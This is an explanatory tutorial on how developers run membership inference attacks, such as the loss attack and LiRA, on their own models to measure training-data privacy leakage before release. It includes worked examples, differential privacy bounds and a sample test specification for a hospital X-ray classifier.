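# Using membership inference attacks to assess a model's privacy risk before release

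## What a membership inference attack is and why developers run one on their own models

A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. A record is one unit of data, such as a patient's blood test or a photograph. Records in the training data are called *members*, records outside it are *non-members*, and the model under attack is the *target model*. Security researchers developed these attacks to find out what an outsider could learn. Developers now also run them on their own models before release to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

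Whether membership is sensitive depends on the dataset. Yoo, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) present SCORPIO in *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy for cancer using routine blood tests*. The model uses routine blood tests and some clinical details to predict whether a cancer patient will benefit from drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Its training data came from 1,628 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, all of whom had cancer. A blood count alone does not reveal this diagnosis, but anyone who has a person's blood results and can establish that they were in the training data learns that the person had cancer. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) use SCORPIO as their example of a dangerous case in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, though they did not attack it. They note that membership may be harmless when the training data covers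 the general population.

Researchers have already attacked a related model, LORIS, which also predicts response to immunotherapy and is hosted for public use on a US government website. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) recovered LORIS's parameters through the public interface and identified, with high confidence, the groups of patients in its training data. In their wider experiments, they could detect a group as small as 35 patients. Identifying a group is easier than identifying one person, as they acknowledge, so the attack falls short of the SCORPIO scenario.

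### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game, which gives it a win rate:

1. A referee picks a record and tosses a coin.
2. On heads the referee trains a model on a dataset that includes the record. On tails the referee trains it without the record.
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and usually knows what kind of data the model learned from.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

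If a fair coin flip decides whether a record goes into the training data, an attacker who guesses blindly whether it was included will be right half the time. Any success beyond that has to come from the model, because nothing else the attacker sees depends on the flip.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different version of the game. Yeom and colleagues train the model once, and the coin decides whether the attacker's record comes from the training set or from the wider population. This takes much less compute because one model serves for thousands of rounds, but the result is an average over records. Measuring how exposed one particular record is requires the first version, with many models. Yeom and colleagues score the attacker by *membership advantage*, which is twice the win rate minus one, so blind guessing scores 0 and an attacker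 who is always right scores 1.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most attacks give each record a *membership score*, where higher means more likely to be a member, and whoever runs the attack chooses the threshold above which to call a record a member. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members above the threshold. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Here are invented counts for one attack at three thresholds, on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

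| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 3% | 1% |
| Middling | 350 | 200 | 35% | 20% |
| Loose | 700 | 500 | 70% | 50% |

Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR. With a fair coin, the win rate is half the TPR plus half of (1 − FPR), and doubling that and subtracting one gives TPR − FPR. So the strict threshold has an advantage of 0.02 and the loose one has an advantage of 0.20.

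The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. Random guessing produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, condenses the plot into one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of members from non-members. Joining the points from the three rows above with straight lines, and adding the corners where the attack flags nothing and everything, gives an AUC of about 0.62. This means that a randomly chosen member has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member about 62% of the time.

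Some papers instead report precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. In the strict row, precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, but that figure depends on the even split between members and non-members. If the attacker's pool held 99 non-members for every member, the same threshold would flag 33 non-members for each member it caught. TPR and FPR do not depend on the ratio of members to non-members, which is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) prefer them in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They also argue that the strict end of the curve matters most for privacy.

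### Why models leak membership

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its *loss*, a measure of error, on the training records. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.70 gives about 0.36. Because training adjusts the parameters to reduce loss on members specifically, members tend to have lower losses than non-members. The simplest attack, the *loss attack*, classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold.

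The difference is largest when a model is *overfitted*, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Yeom and colleagues quantified this link exactly for a very crude attacker, who calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. This attacker's TPR is the model's accuracy on the training data, and the FPR is its accuracy on new data, so the attacker's advantage equals the gap between the two accuracies.

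The crude rule, which uses only accuracy, can miss much of what a model leaks. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had a Google service train a model to sort shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The model was right on 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of new ones, a gap of 0.34. Their attack used all the probabilities in the model's output and reached a precision of 93.5% with a TPR of 99.4%, which is an advantage of roughly 0.92 on an even split of members and non-members. The accuracy gap would have shown a developer only about a third of that leak.

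The size of the gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't predict the leak very well. Two other Google-trained models in the same study had perfect training accuracy and similar accuracy on new data, 67.3% for one that classified people's location histories and 69.3% for one that sorted shoppers into 50 purchasing styles. Attack precision was 67.8% against the first and 86.0% against the second. Shokri and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the number of classes, since more outputs carry more information, and partly to the type of model. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure whose models generalise almost as well as ordinary ones, yet let an attacker with a secret key identify members almost perfectly. Only a malicious programmer would build such a procedure, but it shows that overfitting is sufficient for leakage without being necessary.

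Rare records can be easier to identify as training data than common ones. If a dataset contains hundreds of similar chest X-rays, removing one hardly changes the model's output on it, because the others supply the same pattern. An unusual X-ray has no similar images to make up for its absence, so a model trained on it may confidently give the right answer, while a model trained without it may get it wrong. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset and compared the losses on individual pictures with and without that picture in training. The losses differed much more for some pictures than for others.

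Vitaly Feldman argues that some of this memorisation is necessary for accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail of uncommon cases, and a model has to fit the ones it sees in training to do well on similar ones later. If he is right, careful training will reduce the leak but not remove it. The results of Knolle and colleagues fit this argument. They took explicit steps against overfitting and still found patients whose membership an attacker could infer almost without error, even on datasets where the attack did little better than chance overall.

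Training on a person's record can also affect a model's predictions on other records from that person. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifted a model's predictions on that patient's future records, including some from after their health had changed. The concern here is misdiagnosis, which doesn't require an attacker.

### Differential privacy

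The main formal protection against all this is *differential privacy* (DP). It is a property of the training procedure, which has to involve some randomness, and it limits how much any one record can change what comes out. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible models. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

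The guarantee is that adding or removing one person's record cannot make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. δ covers rare outcomes that exceed this limit, so it should be tiny. Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the size of the dataset.

The inequality turns directly into a limit on membership inference. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models on which a given attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's TPR, and the one on the right is the FPR:

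$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

At ε = 1 the multiplier is about 2.7, so an attacker with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most about 2.7%. The strict row in the table above has a TPR of 3% at an FPR of 1%, which would break that guarantee if the rates were exact, but they are rough estimates based on counts of only 30 and 10. At ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula doesn't limit the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

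Yeom and colleagues derived a simpler limit of e^ε − 1 on advantage when δ is zero. This limit is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but it is useless for ε above about 0.69, where it exceeds the maximum possible advantage of 1. Also applying the inequality with the two datasets swapped gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1.

These worst-case limits hold for every possible attacker, but they do not measure how much a particular model leaks in practice. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of course notes, adds that ε and δ are hard to translate into real-world consequences for a given dataset, and that values that protect privacy well sometimes produce a poor model.

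### What a developer has that an outsider lacks

According to Georgios Kaissis, a senior author of the study by Knolle and colleagues, an outside attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the target's data, and computers running models built on similar data. This last requirement can be an obstacle. When Shokri and colleagues simulated an attacker with no data, they had to generate training records by querying the target model, an average of 156 times for each usable record. Against the 100-style shopping model, precision fell only from 93.5% to 89.6%, but the true positive rate fell from 99.4% to 52.6%.

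A developer has real data from the same source as the training data, including records held out of training, which serve as non-members. The developer also has the exact training recipe, and so can build *reference models*, which many papers call shadow models. These are trained in a similar way on similar data, and they show how a model behaves when a given record is in its training data and when it isn't. A developer who has the resources to train the target model can often train more like it, at least when the model is small. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset for their patient-level audit, and estimate that repeating the entire study would take about 900 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

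The developer's most important advantage is having the true list of members. With it, the developer can check every guess, which an outsider usually can't do, and can count hits and false alarms to compute all the quantities defined above. The developer can therefore use the attack to measure and compare two versions of a model, or one model before and after adding a defence.

Attack results still need careful interpretation. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* describes developers attacking their own models, which classify oncologists' notes. A "teacher" learned from protected patient records, and a "student" learned to imitate the teacher's outputs on a separate set of hospital notes, so that the developers could share the student without sharing anything learned directly from their patients. The attack had an AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence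 interval 0.59 to 0.82) against an overfitted teacher and 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66), close to guessing, against its student. The intervals overlap, so the student's apparent advantage is uncertain. This student had also failed to learn the task and gave nearly the same output for every note. Such a model has nothing to leak, so its low AUC is weak evidence that a working student would resist the attack.

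If an attack succeeds by more than chance would explain, the model leaks at least that much, but a failed attack doesn't prove the model is safe, because a stronger one might still succeed. The MIT notes therefore advise anyone testing a defence to try as hard as possible to break it, and to conclude only that it "might be a good one" if they fail. An attack gives a lower bound on the leak, while differential privacy gives an upper bound, and the two can be far apart.

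### Attribute inference and data extraction

An attacker might also want to learn more than membership. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to fill in the rest, for instance by testing which possible genotype of a patient best fits the model's output. Any useful model allows some success at this, because a real link it has learned between visible traits and a disease helps to guess the disease in anyone, whether or not they were in the training data. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only the attacker's extra success on members compared with non-members. They proved that any attacker with this advantage can be converted into a membership attacker that also has an advantage, but they had no similar result in the other direction. So a training procedure that allowed no membership inference at all would also prevent this extra success at attribute inference,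 but finding a membership leak doesn't show that anyone can fill in missing fields.

In *data extraction*, the attacker recovers whole training records from the model. According to the MIT notes, the usual method for a language model is to generate many passages and then run a membership inference attack to pick out those that were probably in the training data. Researchers used a refined version of this method to recover hundreds of memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. Membership inference is thus a component of the more damaging attack, where false alarms are a serious problem because they make the real training passages hard to find.

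A membership attacker has to know something about the person already, whereas extraction can start from nothing. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about models trained on health records, and argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially when the data contains no names. By this reasoning, an attack that worked with much less information about the person would be far more worrying. Knolle and colleagues tested roughly that on emergency-department records by blanking out everything except age, sex, vital signs and the main complaints. The attack became weaker in general, but it still worked well on a subset of patients.

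### From a published attack to a developer's tool

Before membership inference was applied to machine learning, Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics about a pool of genomes could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in the pool. Shokri and colleagues tested whether trained models could similarly reveal which records they were trained on, assuming an attacker who could only send in inputs and read the outputs. They trained reference models on data whose membership they knew, labelled each output "in" or "out", and trained another model to tell the two apart. On shopping records, the attack's median precision across classes was 94% against a model from Google's service and 74% against one from Amazon's in its default setting. On Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70% for half of the classes. They also proposed that services like Google's could use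 the attack to measure the leakage from a specific model and to check whether a defence worked.

Tools for running these attacks on one's own models arrived around 2020. Song and Marn (2020), in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow*, announced a module that Google had first used internally. They reasoned that differential privacy adds noise designed for worst cases and can reduce accuracy a lot, while a membership test needs no retraining and returns a "vulnerability score" for the model as it stands. They found that simple measures such as stopping training early often lowered the score. OpenMined's *ML Privacy Meter* describes another tool, which simulates attackers with different amounts of knowledge and also scores individual records. It was meant partly for the impact assessments that European data protection law requires. OpenMined also suggests using it to choose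 the differential privacy parameter ε, by measuring the leak at several values and keeping the most accurate model whose risk is tolerable.

According to Carlini and colleagues, most privacy analysis of models in production relied on libraries of this kind by 2021. They also found that most published attacks were bad at identifying any member with confidence, and that their own, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), confidently identified members about ten times as often. They warned that models that had passed the older tests might not pass this one.

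## Designing the test: attacker, unit of privacy and comparison data

Before running an attack, a developer has to decide what the attacker can see and know, whether to protect records or people, what the result should describe, and which records to compare. The last decision is the most urgent because the developer has to set the comparison data aside before training the model.

### What the attacker sees and knows

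*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define privacy attacks, distinguishes several levels of access to a model. An attacker with *black-box* access sends in inputs and reads the outputs. Some services return a probability for every class, while others, such as some spam filters, return only the predicted label. An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's weights, for example because the developer installed the model on customers' devices. *Grey-box* access lies in between, and the attacker may know the architecture or which public model the developer started from.

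A developer who plans to keep the weights private can't assume that attackers will be limited to black-box access. Queries are sometimes enough to reconstruct a model, as happened with the parameters of LORIS, the immunotherapy model. An attacker who does this gains white-box access.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Most published attacks assume that the attacker has the exact record, the training recipe and data from a similar source. Changing any of these can change the result a lot:

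- **The record.** *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* describes a test that gives the model only part of a patient's history. The model passes if no prompt that reveals membership also uniquely identifies the patient, for example through a rare diagnosis.
- **Similar data.** Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, attacked models that predict how a recording of a patient's brain activity will continue. When their reference models could train on the people under test, one attack caught 15.8% of member records at an FPR of 0.01%. When the reference models trained only on other people, it caught 0.67%.
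- **The rest of the training data.** The strongest attacker knows every training record except the one in question. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, gave an attacker this knowledge and saw the mean AUC rise from 0.601 to 0.792.

Developers usually test against a stronger attacker than they expect to face, because a weak attack's failure proves little about privacy and because they can't recall published weights if someone later invents a better attack.

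Testing with a strong attacker can also exaggerate the risk. If the attack works only when the attacker has the other 19,999 training records, few outsiders could repeat it. Salem and colleagues say the assumed attacker should ideally match real ones, so it makes sense to run a realistic attack too and report both results.

### One record or one person

A patient may contribute one X-ray or thirty. Testing each X-ray separately measures *record-level* membership. *User-level* membership is whether any of a person's data was in the training set. Salem and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the GDPR focus on the person. User-level membership is also easier to infer, because an attacker can combine many weak clues from a person's records into strong evidence.

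Suppose the model's output on each of a patient's 50 records is 1.1 times as likely if the patient was in the training data as if they were not. If the records were independent, the combined evidence would favor membership by 1.1^50, or about 117 to 1. Records from one person are rarely independent, so the real ratio would be lower, but the combined evidence can still be strong.

Johansson and colleagues combined records in this way. They cut each person's brain recording into 14,881 overlapping windows and ran LiRA, which compares the target model's behaviour on a record with that of reference models trained with and without it. Against one forecasting model, LiRA identified 7.41% of member windows at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When each person's windows were combined, it identified every member with no false positives. A developer who tested only individual windows would have badly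 underestimated the risk.

The perfect score comes from a small test, with 20 people in the training data and 20 non-members in each of five runs. Against an older type of model, the same attack identified only 31% of people. In a related experiment on household electricity use, both the record-level and the user-level rates fell as the number of people grew. But even a small fraction of the windows from someone's brain recording gave an attacker strong results.

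The attacker may not need the actual training records. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) considers an attacker who has other images of the same person, a natural assumption for systems that recognise people across cameras. A hospital could test for this by keeping one X-ray per patient out of training.

The choice of unit also determines who counts as a non-member. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) paired each training slice of a scan with a nearby non-training slice from the same case, giving 43,828 pairs. The pairing removes most differences in anatomy, so the comparison is a good test of whether the model memorised individual slices. It can't show whether the model reveals that a patient took part, because both slices in a pair come from the same patient. A user-level test needs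 non-members who contributed no training data.

### One model, one procedure or one record

A leakage test can assess a particular model, the procedure that produced it, or the risk to one record. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) define a separate membership game for each in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*. The games differ in what the referee keeps fixed between rounds.

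In all of them, the attacker uses a form of the loss attack. To set its threshold, the attacker chooses a tolerable FPR, collects losses from cases where the record was not in the training data, and takes the matching percentile. With a tolerance of 1% and 1,000 such losses, the threshold is about the tenth lowest. Each game needs a different collection of losses:

| What the result describes | Fixed between rounds | Losses that set the threshold | Threshold depends on |
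|---|---|---|---|
| The training procedure, on average | Nothing | Many non-members, on many reference models | The record's label |
| One trained model | The dataset and the model | Many non-members, on the target model | The model |
| One record, on average over datasets | The record | That record, on reference models trained without it | The record |
| One record in one dataset | The record and all the other training data | That record, on models retrained on the same data without it | The record and the dataset |

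The one-model game needs no reference models, but it applies the same threshold to easy and hard records. A textbook X-ray might have a loss of 0.02 whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange one might have a loss of 0.4 if the model trained on it and 2.5 otherwise. A shared threshold of 0.1 would flag the textbook X-ray as a member even when it isn't, and miss the strange one even when it is a member. A threshold of 1 set for the strange X-ray would identify it correctly when it is a member.

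Ye and colleagues compared these approaches on models trained on shopping records, at an FPR of about 5%. With one threshold per model, the attack identified 6.6% of 500 members, hardly better than guessing. With one threshold per record, it identified 20.4%, and when it used models retrained on the same data without the record, it identified 81.6%. Outsiders can rarely run this last test because they would need all the other training records. A developer has those records but must train a new set of models for every record tested, which is only practical for a few records or a small model.

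Guépin and colleagues argue that developers should keep the dataset fixed, because the model they release was trained on one specific dataset. A record that stands out in one sample of patients may have several close matches in another, so averaging over samples hides the risk to that record. To measure a record's risk, the researchers trained half of their models on the real dataset and the other half on the same dataset with that record swapped for another. The models otherwise differed only in their random starting weights.

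They first tried this on a generator of synthetic data trained on 1,000 census records. They called a record high-risk if the attack on it had an AUC above 0.8. The usual method, which draws a new dataset for each model, missed 94% of the records that were high-risk in the real dataset. Part of that figure comes from the sharp cutoff, since a record that scores 0.81 on the real dataset and 0.79 by the usual method counts as a miss. The typical difference between the two AUCs was only 0.07. The miss rate was lower, at 40%, for an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures. Averaging over datasets is still the right choice for a developer who will retrain the model every few months on new patients and wants to assess the training procedure.

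That average has its own trap. Developers normally draw every reference model's training set from one limited pool, so the sets overlap and the models resemble each other more than they would with fresh data. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this makes the attack look too strong. If each model trains on N records from a pool of N₊, the variance of its outputs shrinks by a factor of roughly

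$$f = 1 - \frac{N}{N_+}$$

When each model trains on half the pool, f is 0.5. If outputs are normally distributed, as Jälkö and colleagues assume, a true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as about 0.77. Dividing the measured variances by f corrects for this, but it can overcorrect when much of the variation comes from random starting weights. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also offer a version that separates this variation from the rest but needs more computation. A developer who keeps the dataset fixed, as Guépin and colleagues recommend, doesn't need the correction.

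### Choosing members and non-members

A membership test compares two groups of records, and the only systematic difference between them should be that one group was in the training data. Ye and colleagues give the example of a test in which all members are red and all non-members are blue. An attack could separate them perfectly by colour even if the model leaked nothing.

In practice, differences between members and non-members can be hard to notice. Suppose a hospital trains a model on X-rays from 2018 to 2023 and uses X-rays from 2024 as non-members, but it bought a new scanner in January 2024. The model may have higher losses on the 2024 images because the new scanner makes them look unfamiliar. The loss attack would then appear to detect membership even though it was detecting the change of scanner.

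Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found this problem in eight published test sets, several of them for language models. In one, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events from 2023 onwards. The paper's "blind" rule classified a page as a member if every date in it was before 2023, without querying a model. It identified 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%, while the best published attack, which did query the model, identified 43.2%. A simple classifier based on which words each page contained identified 94.7%.

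Narrowing the gap in dates doesn't fully solve the problem. Another test set compared research papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a tag used for a conference with a March deadline. Matching the two groups on average isn't enough either, because results at a very low FPR depend on unusual records, and those can still contain details that reveal which group they came from.

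A developer can avoid most of this by drawing members and non-members at random from one pool before training. For a user-level test, all of a person's records should go in the same group. The developer also has to keep the non-members' records out of tuning. Johansson and colleagues used one group of people to decide when to stop training and a separate group as non-members. The number of non-members to hold back depends mainly on the lowest FPR the developer wants to measure.

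The developer should remove near-duplicates before drawing the members and non-members. If a non-member has a near-copy in the training data, the model may treat it like a member, which raises the FPR and makes the leak look smaller. Removing only the non-members that match a training record makes the leak look larger. Salem and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half of all the records are identical. If the developer removes non-members that also appear in training, that common record will appear only among the members. An attacker can then identify half the members with no false positives by flagging that record, without looking at the model.

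A blind check is worth running even after a random draw, in case something went wrong. The developer trains a classifier to separate members from non-members using only the records themselves, then tests it on records left out of its training. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means the groups differ. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* included two such classifiers. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead reruns the whole attack on a model trained on entirely different data. Any success against that model must come from differences between the groups, so only the additional success against the real target counts as a leak.

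### Why an outsider can't establish the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that membership inference cannot prove to a court that a company trained a large model on someone's work. The accuser would need to show that the attack rarely gives a false alarm. For a particular article, that means knowing how often the attack would flag it if the company had trained the model without it. The accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact recipe, and couldn't afford to retrain the model anyway.

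Testing the attack on articles published after the model's training ended is unreliable, because the attack may detect an article's date rather than whether it was in the training data. Comparing a published work with unpublished alternatives also fails, because other web pages mention the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because so many other pages mention him.

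They allow some exceptions, such as planting a random string in the work before publishing it. If the model ranks the planted string among the most familiar 1% of all the strings the author could have chosen, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This works only if the string had no influence on anything else in the training data.

A developer is in a much better position, because they chose at random who went into the training data and can train more models. But a developer who tests only one model can still be misled about individual records. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain X-ray would have a very low loss on it, and that other non-members always have high losses. The true FPR for that X-ray is 50%, yet testing thousands of other non-members on the released model would give an estimate of zero. To make claims about one record, a developer therefore needs to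 test it on models trained without it.

### Audit mode and attack mode

The developer can also use its list of members to choose an attack's threshold, which can make the attack stronger. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore run each attack in two modes. In *audit mode*, they use the true membership labels to find the best settings, mainly thresholds. In *attack mode*, they choose the settings using reference models trained on separate data from the same source.

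For an image classifier with 100 classes, LiRA's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members was 74.2% in audit mode and 67.5% in attack mode. Another attack, which predicts a separate threshold for each record, scored 80.5% in both modes. The gap between LiRA's two scores shows how much its accuracy depends on a well-chosen threshold. A future attacker may find a better way to choose one, so the gap isn't a safety margin.

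Small gaps may also be noise. Against a model trained with differential privacy, LiRA did worse in audit mode (50.0%) than in attack mode (54.2%), which could not happen if the audit settings were the best available. Chen and colleagues trained only five reference models where an attack needed them, so their results are weak evidence of how LiRA performs with many more.

### A specification for a hospital classifier

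Suppose a hospital has built a system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and wants to offer it through a public website that returns a rounded probability. After removing near-duplicates, it has 70,000 X-rays from 30,000 patients. Its test specification might look like this:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker reads exact probabilities. Repeat with the rounded ones the website will show. |
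| Knowledge | The attacker has all of a patient's X-rays, the training recipe and X-rays from similar patients. Repeat with one X-ray per patient. |
| Unit | The patient. Combine the scores of a patient's X-rays into one score. |
| Questions | How many members can an attacker pick out of this model? Which patients does it expose most? |
| Split | Assign whole patients at random: 20,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 8,000 as non-members. |
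| Reference models | Use the same recipe, with 20,000 patients drawn at random from the 28,000 members and non-members. Report results with and without the correction for a limited pool. |
| Individual patients | Set a separate threshold for each patient. For the 20 who appear most exposed, retrain on the real dataset with and without them. |
| Blind check | Train a classifier on 80% of the members and non-members, using only X-rays, dates and scanner types, and test it on the rest. If its AUC is outside 0.48 to 0.52, find the cause before running any attack. |
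| Thresholds | Audit mode: choose thresholds on half the patients, using the true labels, and measure on the other half. Attack mode: choose them from reference models trained on other patients. |
| Results to report | AUC, and TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. The stricter rate allows four false alarms among the 4,000 non-members in the half used for measurement. |

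## Running the attack step by step

After choosing the records and the attacker's access, the developer can run the loss attack first, because it needs only the target model and takes minutes, and then run a stronger attack that uses reference models.

### Why one loss threshold isn't enough

Yeom and colleagues first described the loss attack in a randomised form. If the loss is always at most B, the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the record's loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage is then the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by B. The usual version today drops the randomness and compares the loss with a fixed threshold.

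They also worked out the best threshold for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, when the errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the errors on new records have twice the standard deviation of the errors on training records. The best rule then flags any record whose error is below 1.36 training standard deviations. It catches 83% of members and wrongly flags 50% of non-members, an advantage of 0.32. An attacker who knows only the training standard deviation and uses it as the threshold still has an advantage of 0.30.

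These averages don't show a serious weakness of the loss attack. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. The attack was good at ruling pictures out but almost useless for identifying members, with a TPR of zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

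The lowest losses belong mostly to easy pictures, which, like the textbook X-ray described earlier, have low losses whether or not the model trained on them. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the AUC by about two points on CIFAR-10 but didn't improve the TPR at low FPRs, so the attack needs a separate baseline for each record.

### LiRA

LiRA gets that baseline from reference models. It estimates how confident a model would be about a record with and without that record in training, and then checks which case fits the target model better. The statistical justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma: among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the record is a member divided by its probability if it isn't. Nobody can compute this ratio for a whole neural network, so Carlini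 and colleagues compute it for a single number, the model's confidence in the correct label. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train N reference models with the target's recipe, each on a random half of the available records. Keep a table showing which model trained on which records. Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256 models and arranged the halves so that every record had 128 IN models and 128 OUT models.
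2. Run every record through every reference model. Take the probability p that the model gives to the correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), the *logit-scaled confidence*.
3. For each record, calculate the mean and standard deviation of φ over its IN models, and separately over its OUT models. Treat each set as a normal distribution.
4. Run the record through the target model and calculate φ in the same way.
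5. Calculate the log-likelihood ratio, which is the record's membership score:

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}^{-1}} + \frac{(\phi - \mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(\phi - \mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2}$$

6. Do this for all members and non-members, then vary the threshold on Λ to obtain the TPR at each FPR.

Step 2 converts the probabilities to the logit scale because they pile up near 0 and 1, so a normal distribution describes them badly. Taking the logarithm alone doesn't help much, because the losses are still heavily skewed. The logit scale spreads out the crowded values, so probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The fit is still only approximate, and a poor fit weakens the attack but doesn't ruin it. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) sorted CIFAR-10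 pictures by how closely their IN and OUT values followed normal distributions. Their own attack, which makes the same assumption, had a TPR of 9.6% at an FPR of 0.1% on the third that fitted best and 7.5% on the third that fitted worst.

The same reference models can be used to test every record, since each record is in the training data of some models and not others. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them would take about 26 hours on one machine. For large models, training the reference models is still the main obstacle to routine testing, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026).

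The split can be uneven. The hospital classifier specified above trains on 20,000 of 28,000 patients. If its reference models do the same, each patient will be in the training data of about 71% of them, or roughly 91 IN models and 37 OUT models out of 128. Training each reference model on 14,000 patients would balance the numbers, but models with less data tend to overfit more, so the reference models would no longer behave like the target. Drawing all the training sets from one pool also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, so the correction for a limited pool still applies.

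When Carlini and colleagues deliberately trained reference models differently from the target, the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) hardly mattered, and a similar architecture worked almost as well as the same one. Differences in *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of each picture) had the largest effect. A developer knows all of these settings, so can match them in the reference models.

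### One record worked through

Suppose that for one X-ray, the IN models have a mean φ of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the OUT models have a mean of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The target model's φ is 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6% for the correct diagnosis. The score is

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{1.5}{1.0} + \frac{(5.5-2.0)^2}{2 \times 1.5^2} - \frac{(5.5-6.0)^2}{2 \times 1.0^2} = 0.41 + 2.72 - 0.13 \approx 3.0$$

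Since e³ is about 20, the target's output is about 20 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't. The probability of membership also depends on how common members are among the candidates. It is about 95% if half of the candidates are members, and about 17% if one in a hundred is.

For a more typical X-ray, φ might average 7.0 across the IN models and 6.8 across the OUT models, both with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the target's φ is 7.0, its loss is lower than on the first X-ray, so the loss attack would rank this X-ray as more likely to be a member. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership.

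The 0.41 in the first calculation arises because IN models vary less from one another than OUT models do. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, separate this term from the rest and argue that its importance varies by type of model. Training on a picture greatly reduces the variation between image classifiers, but in the GPT-2 language models they tested, the variation hardly changed, leaving mostly the shift in the mean. They use this difference to estimate leakage without training reference models.

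Unequal spreads also make Λ negative again in the first example when φ is above about 14, because such a high value is even less typical of the narrow IN distribution than of the wide OUT one. A φ of 14 means a probability within about a millionth of 1. If many records reach values this high, the developer should check the arithmetic before trusting the scores.

### Online and offline versions

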